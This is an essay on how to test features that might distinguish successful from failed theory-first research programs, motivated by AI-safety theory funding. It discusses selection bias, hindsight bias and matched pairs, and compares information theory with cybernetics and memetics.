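# Features proposed to distinguish successful from failed theory-first research programs

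## Theory-first research programs and why their features matter

A theory-first research program develops concepts and theorems before the experiments or devices they are meant to explain or guide. In computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can calculate, logicians established the central results in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, identified limits on communication that engineers spent decades learning to approach. Other programs were less successful, such as cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener and others launched in the 1940s as a single science of control and communication in animals and machines. Parts of it survive in other fields, but the unified discipline faded.

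A theory-first program is hard to judge while it is still running, because the devices needed to test it may not exist yet. Large sums now depend on such judgments. In 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving awarded up to $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit for rigorous research on AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution runs experiments as well as theory, but its founders rely on theory to decide which directions are worth automating. Under their earlier name, Sequent, they wrote that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They also wrote that all of Resolution's bets could fail.

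A funder in that position would like to know of a distinguishing feature, meaning a property that people could see before they knew a program's outcome and that is more common in programs that later succeeded than in those that failed.

### AI alignment and agent foundations

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) frames it as the validation question of whether the AI is trying to do what its user or principal (the party it acts for) wants.

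Part of the difficulty arises before training starts. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) describes a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If nobody defines "benefit" and the engineers measure time spent on the platform instead, material that leaves people angry or addicted can score well. A system with a good goal can also cause harm if its beliefs are false. For example, a delivery drone will set a pizza down in traffic if its map labels a highway as the destination. Levine therefore asks for definitions of *goal* and *belief* precise enough that a researcher could use them to measure an AI system's goals and beliefs, or find that it has none.

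Agent foundations is research that seeks a mathematical account of agency, goals, optimization and related concepts, mainly to make powerful AI safe. Its researchers want to know, for example, how to tell whether a machine-learning system is or contains an agent, and whether a system can be very good at steering the world toward some outcome while the part of the world it steers stays inherently limited (both questions are from *My research agenda in agent foundations*). An answer to the first question could inform safety tests on real systems, and an answer to the second could inform the design of systems with limited effects.

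The field is small. Iliad's *Announcing*, the call for applications to the Agent Foundations 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a planned attendance of about 35. The topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction (a way of giving something like probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved). Dovetail, a group in the field led by Alex Altair, has a grant from ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research. In *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail accepts the common description that the field's researchers have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. They do roughly agree on which problems they would like such a set to solve.

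### The argument from precedent

The usual reason for expecting mathematics to help with machines that nobody has built is that it has done so before. In his post *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compares his field with computability theory. Computation does not depend on what a computer is made of, so once people had a definition that captured it, they could answer important questions about it without checking physical machines. Altair thinks the same is true of agency. In his view, researchers already have the information they need from decades of living among agents and talking to one another, but they don't yet understand it.

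Altair does not claim that pure thought can produce a theory from nothing. He concedes that Archimedes could hardly have arrived at computability theory, because nothing in Archimedes' life pointed toward the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed it, even without transistors, if they had believed that the fate of the world depended on it. He adds that people invented the first fully general programming languages before they built fully general computers, and that much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the hardware.

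Altair had described the mechanism a year earlier, in a dialogue that Elizabeth (2024) published as *Empirical vs. Mathematical Joints of Nature*. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians shared an intuition that there are some calculations a person could actually carry out. They called such a procedure an "effective method" and proposed formal definitions of it. Alan Turing then described an idealised machine that follows an algorithm, and other mathematicians found the description compelling. Over the next few years they proved that the rival definitions were either equivalent to Turing's or narrower. Shannon, as Altair tells it, did much the same for "information" by deriving his definition from axioms that seemed intuitively right and proving theorems that would clearly be useful to people who build communication systems.

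In the account that Alex Altair and Elizabeth work through, each man resolved a confusion so well that everyone else adopted the result and moved on. Neither was trying to predict data. Altair expects that if agent foundations ever gets its paradigm, it will likewise come from a framework that people read and recognise as right. He answered "Oh, no" when Elizabeth asked whether the field was already reducing anyone's confusion.

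In *How theory can help AI safety*, on its wiki, Dovetail says it hopes to tell engineers which whole categories of work are worth their time, and doesn't really expect to give them numbers they can plug in. It adds two precedents. Einstein's equation relating mass to energy gave people a reason to look harder at radioactivity long before anyone understood the nucleus. Chaos theory, combined with observations of what sort of system the weather is, gives a strong justification for not trying to forecast a month ahead. Dovetail hopes that a mathematical description of an AI design that accepts correction would similarly give engineers a reason to build to that specification.

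The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) make the same argument, with cryptography as their precedent. One of them, Shafi Goldwasser, co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She started the institute with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety group to do so. They point out that cryptographers used to invent an encryption scheme, watch someone break it and patch the hole. Researchers then wrote down definitions of security and invented mechanisms that met them under explicit mathematical assumptions, and these mechanisms have held up through decades of attack. RESI's founders want to take the same approach to superintelligent AI.

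A separate argument often accompanies the one from precedent. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a reply to Altair's post, argues that nobody gets a second try with a superintelligence that has escaped control, so the models of it have to be right before anyone can experiment. This may well be true, and it is a reason to want a theory, but it isn't evidence about whether one can be found.

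### What the list of successes leaves out

The longest comment on Altair's post came from an anonymous reader, a self-described outsider to AI safety, who questioned the precedents. The reader argued that people hear about the mathematics that turned out to be useful, because that makes a good story, but not about the rest. In the reader's view, the great majority of pure mathematics will never have a practical application, including most of what is compact and elegant. Computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea that formalises well, so saying that agency is like computation assumes what is in dispute.

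The objection applies easily to the way people on these forums collect examples. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, for instance, is a request for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, and it opens with Shannon. Such a list is a sensible way to find out what great discoveries look like, but it doesn't show how often attempts at them succeed.

A commenter, aysja, replied with more successes, including Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The commenter also argued that most experiments are forgotten too, so a high failure rate alone doesn't count against theory in particular, and that a base rate (the share of attempts that succeed) ignores how much each success is worth. If concepts from philosophical and mathematical thinking account for a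 very large share of scientific progress, as aysja believes, theory-first research can be a good bet even if it rarely succeeds.

The first of these points is weaker than it looks. The anonymous reader answered that experiments are for discarding ideas, whereas a theory that is never tested by experiment can stay correct and irrelevant forever. The second point is right, since a one-in-a-hundred chance at another information theory would be worth a few dozen salaries. But the same reasoning applies to every ambitious theory-first program, including those that will fail. It supports spending something on theory but doesn't help a funder choose among proposals.

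More examples would not settle the matter either, because nobody has counted the programs that failed and were forgotten. Counted generously, aysja's list has eight entries. It would have the same eight whether people had started sixteen programs of comparable ambition, which would mean that half succeed, or eight hundred, which would mean that one in a hundred does. The anonymous reader's claim that approaches which ignore experiment "almost universally fail" is also about a rate, and the comment gives no count to support it.

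Anyone attempting a full count would still have to decide which programs to include. Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, found Altair's comparison illuminating but pointed out that a theory of agents might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove a number of neat things but have to observe and simulate for much of the rest. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had once argued that planetary motion is a poor model for the study of intelligence because it is unusually easy to formalise, unlike the question of what makes people happy or start-ups succeed. In the same thread, Ngo wrote that he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Well-informed people can evidently look at the same history and choose either comparison.

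A property that someone can check in both successful and failed programs could advance the argument. People do appeal to elegance, but it distinguishes the two groups poorly. Einstein's theory was elegant, but if the anonymous reader is right, so is a vast amount of mathematics that nobody outside the subject will ever use. Altair's own criterion is that everyone who reads the work feels their confusion lift. As he acknowledged in his conversation with Elizabeth, this has a similar weakness, because people can feel that way even when their beliefs make no sense.

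### Five candidates, and what counts as success

Five other properties look more promising:

- A measurable central quantity is a number that the theory is mainly about and that people can work out for real cases, as engineers can with Shannon's entropy.
- Reproducible exemplar results are solved problems that outsiders can rework for themselves and use as models for solving further ones ("exemplar" is the term of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science).
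- An engineering practice that needs the theory exists when people who build things keep running into a difficulty that the theory would remove.
- Exactly stated problems are open questions so precise that researchers who disagree about everything else would still agree on whether someone had answered them.
- Sustained patronage means money, posts and institutional protection over years.

Checking any of these features against history requires sorting past programs into successes and failures. Here, a program counts as a success if people outside it used its results, or built on them, for roughly the purpose it had announced, and as a failure if they had not done so by a given date.

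The clause about the announced purpose changes some familiar verdicts, or at least what they are evidence for. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One of them, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing designed his machines to settle a question in pure logic posed by the mathematician David Hilbert. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version. If dsj is right, Turing's work achieved its purpose as soon as logicians accepted the answer, and the computers were an additional benefit. The work would still be a success, but it would be a less direct precedent for a program that sets out to make machines safe than Altair's post suggests.

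The standard is demanding for living programs. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* gives the group's mission as helping humanity navigate the creation of powerful AI safely, and one of the group's stated bets is that its mathematical conclusions will apply in practice to the AI systems society builds. Theorems that only other agent foundations researchers cite would therefore count as a failure, however good they were. Negative results could count as success, since Resolution and RESI both say they are looking for obstacles and impossibility proofs as well as methods. If AI developers dropped an approach to alignment because of a proof that it cannot work, that proof would be in use for its announced purpose. Dovetail also admits that its research problems lack well-defined success criteria, because each one requires finding a definition that people will come to accept. The criterion of outside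 use partly gets around this, because an outsider can check whether anyone else has taken up a definition.

The date matters because failed programs can come back. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose cybernetics as the missing science of AI agents and turn six of its classical laws into six principles for designing agents that run for a long time without drifting off their task. This one paper has not revived the discipline, and cybernetics still counts as a failure as of 2026. If people who build AI agents started working from those principles, cybernetics would have to be reclassified, and anyone scoring its features with that outcome in mind would see them differently.

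## How to test a proposed feature against past programs

Suppose someone proposes that successful theory-first programs tend to have a measurable central quantity. Testing that against history takes five steps:

1. Write down what the program was trying to do, in its founders' own words if possible.
2. Fix a date when the program was under way but nobody could yet know how it would end.
3. State a rule for when the feature counts as present. For a central quantity, the rule might be that two outsiders who work it out for the same system get the same number.
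4. Score the program using only documents from that date or earlier.
5. Only then look at the outcome, and record the program as a success or a failure.

The order matters because someone who starts from the outcome can unintentionally adjust everything else to fit it. A program usually has more than one aim to choose from, as with Turing, and more than one date on which it looked promising.

Drug research offers a large-scale example of scoring from old records. Arabi and Hutchins (2026), in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, grouped biomedical papers into topics based on how they cite one another. They repeated the grouping for every year back to 1980, using only the citations that existed by that year. A statistical model then used features such as how fast a topic was growing to predict which topics were likely to produce an approved drug. For 81 of 99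 approved drugs, the model flagged the topic before approval, often eight or more years before. The test was not entirely free of hindsight, because the model was trained on topics whose outcomes were already known, but the features came from data that a funder could have had at the time.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

A feature is necessary if no program succeeds without it, and sufficient if every program that has it succeeds. One counterexample refutes either claim. Most features worth discussing only change the odds of success. Some programs with such a feature fail and some without it succeed, so a single case can neither establish nor refute the feature's effect.

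The signal in the drug study is of this weaker kind. It wasn't necessary for success, because 18 of the 99 approved drugs came from topics the model had not flagged in advance. It wasn't sufficient either, because the model had flagged 13 of the 21 drugs Arabi and Hutchins looked at that had seemed promising and then failed in trials. The signal was present for 82 percent of the successes and 62 percent of the failures, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. With so few failures in the sample, even that difference could be luck.

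A feature can be necessary for success and still not help distinguish successful programs from failed ones. Every theory-first program has members who can prove theorems, so a funder can't use that to judge which programs will succeed.

### Choosing only successes

In the 1970s and 1980s, many scholars tried to explain why a few developing countries had grown so quickly. They studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, saw that all five governments had tightly controlled organised labour, and concluded that controlling labour helps growth. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that they also needed to study slow-growing countries, which might repress labour just as much.

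Geddes tested whether labor repression was linked to faster growth by scoring developing countries from 1 (free unions and regular legal strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly controlled, or severe violence against workers) and comparing the scores with growth in output per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth within East Asia but only 7 percent across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything.

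The East Asian result shows that researchers can select cases by outcome without intending to. A specialist might study those countries only because they are familiar, but the region grew faster than the others, so choosing by region amounted to choosing by outcome. A historian who takes theory-first programs from textbooks does much the same, because textbooks rarely describe programs that failed.

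Including a few failures helps, though it may not be enough. In Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, based mainly on France, Russia and China, military pressure from abroad plays a large part in starting them. Skocpol did use contrasting cases, but not for that part of the argument. Geddes therefore looked at Latin American countries that had the social structure the theory requires. She found seven cases in which a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, but had no revolution within twenty years. Only Bolivia's revolution fitted the theory, and two others occurred without such a defeat beforehand. Geddes did not regard this as a refutation, because she had not picked her countries at random either.

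The date chosen for judging a program can also bias the verdict. Albert Hirschman based his argument that countries eventually learn to control inflation partly on a history of Chile that stopped in 1961. Chilean inflation had just fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 percent, then risen to 10 percent. By 1973, Chile had hyperinflation. A reasonable protection is to judge every theory-first program the same number of years after its launch, even though some theories need longer than others.

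### Knowing how it ended

A historian who includes failed programs still knows which ones failed. Judging whether a program had a feature while knowing its outcome is hindsight scoring, and psychologists have measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgment.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) had students in Israel read short accounts of real events that they were unlikely to know about. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and came with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group of students estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened. Each group was given a different outcome,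 so three of the four were false. These students also estimated how probable each outcome was in light of the account.

Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, people who had been told an outcome rated it more probable than people who had not. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and false outcomes raised the estimates as much as true ones.

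The endings also changed how relevant particular facts seemed, and judging relevance is closer to scoring a program. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkas had. Similarly, a loose definition in a program's founding paper can look like a fruitful start if the program succeeded and an early sign of trouble if it failed.

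Trying to disregard the ending barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and their estimates for the announced outcomes were still 9.2 points higher. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the increase was 8.7 points. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various results. Months later, these people overestimated the probabilities they had given to results they believed had happened. A founder's memoirs are therefore poor evidence of what a program had at the start.

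Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Another entry, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, records a successful repeat of a related 1977 study, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. The figure of 10.8 points may well not carry over to historians, but it would be surprising if they were immune to hindsight bias. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), later researchers have found the bias in many kinds of settings, and researchers in other disciplines have implicated it in problems with patent evaluation and historical analysis. The same review says that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect,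 but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. Reading only documents from a fixed date is an attempt to do that.

Interviews with participants have the same weakness as memoirs. The American Management Association's *Blinded by the Halo Effect* describes an experiment in which a researcher told groups at random that they had done well or badly at a task, although they had all done equally well. The groups told they had done well reported that their teams were cohesive and communicated well. Veterans of a famous program are likewise likely to say that it was a close-knit community, whether or not it was.

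Writing down the scoring rule in advance is worthwhile, and *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* provides a template for this when the data already exist. But *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* warns that this can't fully protect researchers from bias if they have already seen the data. This limit applies to information theory, because anyone qualified to score it already knows how it turned out.

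A scorer who really doesn't know how the program turned out would be better. For an obscure program, a mathematician who has never heard of it could score its papers. For famous programs, the scorer could be a language model trained only on old text, which *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes as the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built one from English writing published between 1700 and 1913. So far it is too weak to judge a mathematical paper. It gets 28 percent right on the harder part of a standard set of multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would get about 25. A 1913 cutoff is also too early for information theory or cybernetics. Later text is hard to keep out, too. Luo and colleagues mention a larger model with a 1930 cutoff that still correctly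 names the American president of 1936.

### When the feature is the achievement

Even completely hiding a program's outcome from the scorer does not help if the feature is part of the success. For information theory, having a measurable central quantity may be little more than having succeeded, because Shannon's 1948 paper introduced entropy together with the theorems that made it worth calculating. Shannon had not yet published the measure at the start of 1948, and by the end of the year information theory already had much of what it is famous for.

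One of the two claims can be true without the other, because a theory can define a number that anyone can compute but no outsider needs. A funder in 1949 could therefore have learned something from the fact that Shannon had a measure, since most of the engineering was still to come. That fact could not have helped a funder in 1946 decide whether to pay for the search. A young program that lacks a measure today may simply not have succeeded yet.

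This problem affects the other candidate features to different degrees. Engineers can need a theory long before anyone has one, and people can state a problem exactly without being able to solve it. Reproducible exemplar results are more suspect, because each one is already a small success. Patronage may follow success, because funders like to back work that is already succeeding. For all five features, it helps to check whether the feature was present before outsiders began using the results.

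A similar doubt applies to Arabi and Hutchins's forecasts. Recent growth was among their most informative features, and they suggest that it reflects scientists flocking to an area where they expect exciting results. If so, the model's forecasts are partly based on the scientists' own. Growth may then predict success well, but a theorist can't make a program succeed by persuading more people to join it.

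A test can also be circular because it reuses the evidence that suggested the hypothesis. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* describes researchers who explore a dataset, find a relationship, turn it into a hypothesis and then "test" it on the same data. Similarly, if the idea of a central quantity came from admiring information theory, information theory can't also count as a test of that idea. Geddes thinks studies of successes are ideal for suggesting explanations, provided that somebody tests those explanations on other cases.

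### Matched pairs

A large sample would ease many of these difficulties, and large samples exist for some questions. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) tested an indicator on hundreds of thousands of three-year forecasts. But the indicator was meant to predict which research communities would grow exceptionally fast, and a community can produce more and more papers that nobody outside it uses.

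For theory-first programs, the best available control is a matched pair: two programs of the same period and kind with different outcomes. Information theory and cybernetics are one such pair, and chaos theory and catastrophe theory (two mathematical approaches to irregular and abrupt change) are another. A feature that both programs in a pair shared, such as the same computers or generous postwar budgets, can't by itself explain why only one succeeded.

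Christopher Freeman's group at the University of Sussex used this method on industrial innovation in Project SAPPHO. *Diffusion of Technical Innovation* (Freeman, 1971) reports that the group had found almost no earlier research on failed innovations and a strong tendency to mythologise successful ones. The group paired innovations that used similar technology and aimed at the same market, one that had sold well and one that had not. It identified about 50 such pairs in chemicals and scientific instruments and completed 29.

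Only a few of the 201 measures taken for each pair distinguished the successes from the failures. Nearly all the innovators, successful or not, had organised research departments, took out patents and attempted forecasts, so anyone studying only the successes could have mistaken any of these for the reason they succeeded. The clearest difference was that successful innovators understood their users' needs much better. They also usually put a larger team on development, even when theirs was the smaller firm.

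The finding about users is less secure than the one about team size. Freeman's group relied heavily on interviews after the event, and people whose product has failed are likely to say that they misunderstood their customers. A headcount is harder to revise in hindsight. The group also tested 201 measures, and if none of them had mattered, about ten would still have passed the usual 5 percent significance test by chance.

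The result of the test depends heavily on which failures are compared with which successes. In the drug study, the topics behind approved drugs scored far above random topics and clearly above topics matched for disease, year and size. But most of the drugs that reached late trials and failed had carried the same signal as the successes. Those failures are the relevant comparison for a funder, who rarely has trouble turning down a random proposal. A failed theory-first program is therefore a useful comparison only if able people once took it as seriously as the one that succeeded.

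Historians don't usually choose pairs so carefully. Gisselquist notes in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that scholars often admit they picked their cases for practical reasons and constructed the pairs afterwards. Someone who already believes in central quantities will find it natural to pair information theory with cybernetics. Choosing the pairs before scoring any programs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the famous pairs are known partly for their contrast.

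Comparing even a well-chosen pair of programs can't control for the difficulty of their subjects. Sending messages over a noisy line may be easier to treat mathematically than control in animals and machines together. In that case the easier subject would explain both the measure and the success, and a program on a hard subject would gain little by insisting on a measure. A pair also can't test a feature that both programs share. If both had generous patrons, comparing them can't show whether patronage matters. And two programs of the same period often compete for the same students and grants, so one may have failed partly because the other was succeeding.

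## A central quantity that can be measured

Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* and Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* both appeared in 1948. Both men were mathematicians who had done defence work during the war, and they developed similar measures of information at about the same time. One explanation for why only Shannon's theory lasted is that it centres on a number that anyone can calculate for a real communication line, whereas cybernetics never had such a number for its own subject.

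### From telegraph speed to entropy

The measure was older than Shannon's paper. In 1924 Harry Nyquist, an engineer at AT&T, showed that the speed at which a telegraph line can carry messages grows with the logarithm of the number of levels of current the sender can use. In 1928 Ralph Hartley of Bell Laboratories turned this into a general measure. A sender who picks *n* symbols from an alphabet of *s* symbols can send *s*ⁿ different messages, and Hartley took the logarithm of that number, *n* log *s*, as the amount of information.

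The logarithm makes amounts of information add up as engineers expect. Shannon gives the example of relays, which are switches with two positions. Adding a relay to a bank doubles the number of possible states, and so adds one to the base-2 logarithm of that number. Shannon called this unit a bit, a word he credited to J. W. Tukey.

Hartley's measure treats every message as equally likely and takes no account of noise. Shannon dealt with both. Telegraph operators already knew that some letters are commoner than others, which is why Morse code gives E a single dot. For a source that produces symbols independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, Shannon defined the entropy, in bits per symbol, as

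*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ)

Suppose a source produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Hartley's measure gives two bits per letter, because there are four letters. The entropy is lower, at 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Shannon showed that a sender can reach this figure by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. This code gives the most common letter the shortest codeword and averages 1.75 binary digits per letter, and no code that preserves the message can have a lower average.

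Shannon also proved that his formula is the only one, apart from the choice of unit, with three properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have. Alex Altair relies on this theorem when he describes Shannon as deriving the definition from intuitive axioms. But Shannon wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary" for the theory and that he included it mainly to make the definitions plausible. Their real justification, he wrote, "will reside in their implications". This matters for any program that hopes to find its definitions by intuition, because Shannon didn't think intuition had justified his.

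### A line that gets 11 percent of its digits wrong

Shannon imagined a line carrying 1,000 binary digits per second, of which noise flips one in a hundred. He calculated the transmission rate by subtracting the uncertainty that remains about what was sent once the receiver has seen what arrived. Because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, that uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, which leaves 919 bits per second. Subtracting only the wrong digits would give 990 bits per second, but the same method would credit the line with 500 bits per second even if noise made the output unrelated to the input, because half the digits would still be right by chance.

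The capacity of a channel is the largest value this difference can take over all possible sources. If a channel flips each digit independently with probability *p*, the best source uses 0 and 1 equally often, and the capacity is 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. For a channel that flips 11 percent of digits:

*H*(0.11) = −(0.11 log₂ 0.11 + 0.89 log₂ 0.89) ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50

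The capacity is therefore about half a bit per digit, even though 89 percent of the digits arrive intact.

An engineer without the theory would probably deal with the noise by repeating each digit. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the errors from 11 percent to about 3.4 percent, at a third of the speed. Sending it five times cuts them to about 1.1 percent, at a fifth of the speed. Shannon proved that at any rate below half a bit per digit, some code can make errors on this channel as rare as anyone likes, even though the results of repetition suggest that near-perfect accuracy requires a speed near zero. He also proved that no code can do this at any higher rate.

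Shannon's proof does not identify a code that approaches the limit. It averages the error over a huge class of codes and concludes that at least one must be as good as the average. He wrote that, apart from some trivial and limiting cases, nobody had found an explicit way to approach the limit. But the limit was easy to calculate, and for this channel it was 0.5 bits per digit. An engineer in 1950 whose code ran reliably at 0.2 could therefore tell that a better code might run two and a half times as fast, and that reliable transmission at 0.6 was impossible.

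The measure also worked on natural language, which no engineer had designed. Shannon put the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50 percent, ignoring patterns longer than about eight letters. He got similar estimates from letter and word statistics, from deleting letters and asking someone to restore them, and from results in cryptography. Since such different methods agree, it is reasonable to think they are measuring a real property of the language.

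Hartley's cruder number is better evidence than entropy that such a sign was visible in advance. It was 18 years old by 1946, and a funder then could have seen that communication engineers had a quantity they could calculate and an obvious interest in improving it. The funder would also have seen rivals, such as the logon, a unit of information that Dennis Gabor proposed that year and that did not involve probabilities.

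### What cybernetics lacked

Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* (2015) is a history of cybernetics in America. Karl Stephan explains in a review of the book that Wiener used the term "cybernetic system" for anything that uses information about its output to control itself, as a thermostat does. Wiener claimed that this view applied equally to living things, from single cells to people. Wiener's own book was mathematically dense, but it had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, and grant proposals that mentioned cybernetics did well in the 1950s.

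Cybernetics had a measure of information and plenty of mathematics, including Wiener's methods for separating a signal from noise and predicting its future. In Shannon and Weaver's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949), Weaver noted that Shannon had emphasised how much communication theory owed to Wiener. But Wiener said his subject was control in animals and machines, and a measure of information doesn't show how well a cell or a city regulates itself.

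In cybernetics, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby came closest to supplying a central quantity that could be measured. He defined "variety" as the number of distinct states a thing can be in, much as Hartley counted messages, and proved that a regulator needs enough variety to match the disturbances it has to cancel. Two people can count a thermostat's states and agree, but their counts for a family or an economy depend on what each regards as a distinct state.

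In *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a 2017 review of Kline's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, David Auerbach argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics chiefly because cybernetics was too vague. Information theory remained a technical framework, whereas the legacy of cybernetics "is not tied to any particular set of equations". Auerbach thinks Wiener's picture of organisms exchanging information with their surroundings has remained hard to formulate precisely.

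Kline's own explanation, as Auerbach reports it, is that the founders died and the younger generation was less sympathetic. Benjamin Peters, who also reviewed the book, points to the disunity of the information sciences and mentions that John McCarthy and his colleagues invented the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish their work from cybernetics. These accounts are compatible with Auerbach's. A new generation can use a theorem even if it dislikes the person who proved it, but it is hard to see how a sceptical young engineer in 1968 could have used the claim that animals and machines are alike.

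The pair is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Stephan, engineers kept developing feedback control and information theory after the 1950s but largely stopped calling this work cybernetics. The name stayed with more qualitative work, such as "second-order" cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system. So cybernetics may lack a measurable quantity today partly because the people who could measure things left. Someone who scored the field in 1975 would find less mathematics in it than someone who scored it in 1950, but that difference would be a consequence of the field's decline.

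### The same number in the wrong place

Information theory's central measure was almost too popular outside engineering. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, describes how researchers in the 1950s applied the theory to almost anything. One paper proposed studying birdsong because birds, too, have to communicate through noise. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in its newsletter whether the group should extend its interests to management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

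Shannon replied in 1956 with an editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps been "ballooned" to an importance beyond its accomplishments, and that its basic results were "aimed in a very specific direction" that was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in those fields, but said researchers would have to establish each application through slow work with hypotheses and experiments, not by translating words from one field into another.

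An ornithologist can compute the entropy of a blackbird's song by classifying the notes, counting them and applying the formula, and a colleague who uses the same classification will get the same answer. But capacity matters to an engineer because the engineer can choose a code, and can use the theorem to work out how much a better one could gain. The ornithologist has no code to choose, and would need another reason to care whether the answer was two bits or three. Robert Fano, a colleague of Shannon's, disliked the name "information theory" for a related reason. He said the theory was about the transmission of information, and that lots of people did not understand this.

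### Memetics and the missing unit

Memetics began in 1976, when Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by copying, as genes do. Susan Blackmore's *Gene and Meme* (2018) gives the core definition as "that which is imitated" and lists several criticisms, including that nobody can specify the units. A meme might be a whole symphony, its four opening notes, or the habit of going to concerts. Two researchers counting the memes in a wedding would have no reason to get the same number.

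Memetics had its own journal from 1997 to 2005. In a 2002 paper there, *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics*, Bruce Edmonds warned that memetics would "be selected out" unless it showed it was more than a conceptual framework. A few years later, in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, Blackmore argued that research in several fields had confirmed key predictions of memetics, but she still had to explain why no thriving science had grown out of it. Edmonds wrote an obituary in the journal's final issue that called memetics a "short-lived fad". Tim Tyler, who still defends the idea, objects that the obituary's only empirical evidence was a graph of the word's popularity.

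The lack of a defined unit may not explain why memetics failed. Biologists worked with genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, because they could cross plants and count the offspring. Gene–culture coevolution, a rival approach of about the same age as memetics, hasn't settled what the units of culture are either, yet it is now widely accepted among evolutionary scientists. Its models typically follow how common a chosen trait is in a population, such as the share of adults who drink milk, which a survey can measure. Memetics had nothing comparable to count. Critics also argued that memes do not exist and that the analogy with genes is false, so the failure can't be attributed to measurement alone.

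### Measurement usually comes late

The cases so far favour measurable quantities, but in a 1961 essay on measurement in physics, Thomas Kuhn gave a reason not to demand them too early. *Kuhn and Measurement*, William Fisher's summary, says Kuhn thought the vast majority of measurements in natural science are "mopping up operations" after a theoretical breakthrough. In the journals, Kuhn saw scientists struggling to make the numbers agree with a theory they did not doubt, although textbooks give the impression that scientists collect numbers and then find a theory to fit them. Often scientists could not get good numbers until they knew what numbers to expect.

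*Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Alisa Bokulich and Federica Bocchi, describes one of Kuhn's examples, the pendulum. Newton's theory gives the motion of an ideal pendulum, with a weightless string and no air. A laboratory pendulum has a string with weight and swings through air, so the first comparison between theory and measurement was rough. Physicists needed the theory to know what counted as a disturbance, and they then worked hard to find out how to reduce each one and how much to allow for what remained.

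On this view, a young program without measured values may simply be at an early stage. But Kuhn was describing physicists who already had a theory they trusted, so his account of mopping up doesn't excuse the lack of measured values in a program that is still looking for its basic definitions.

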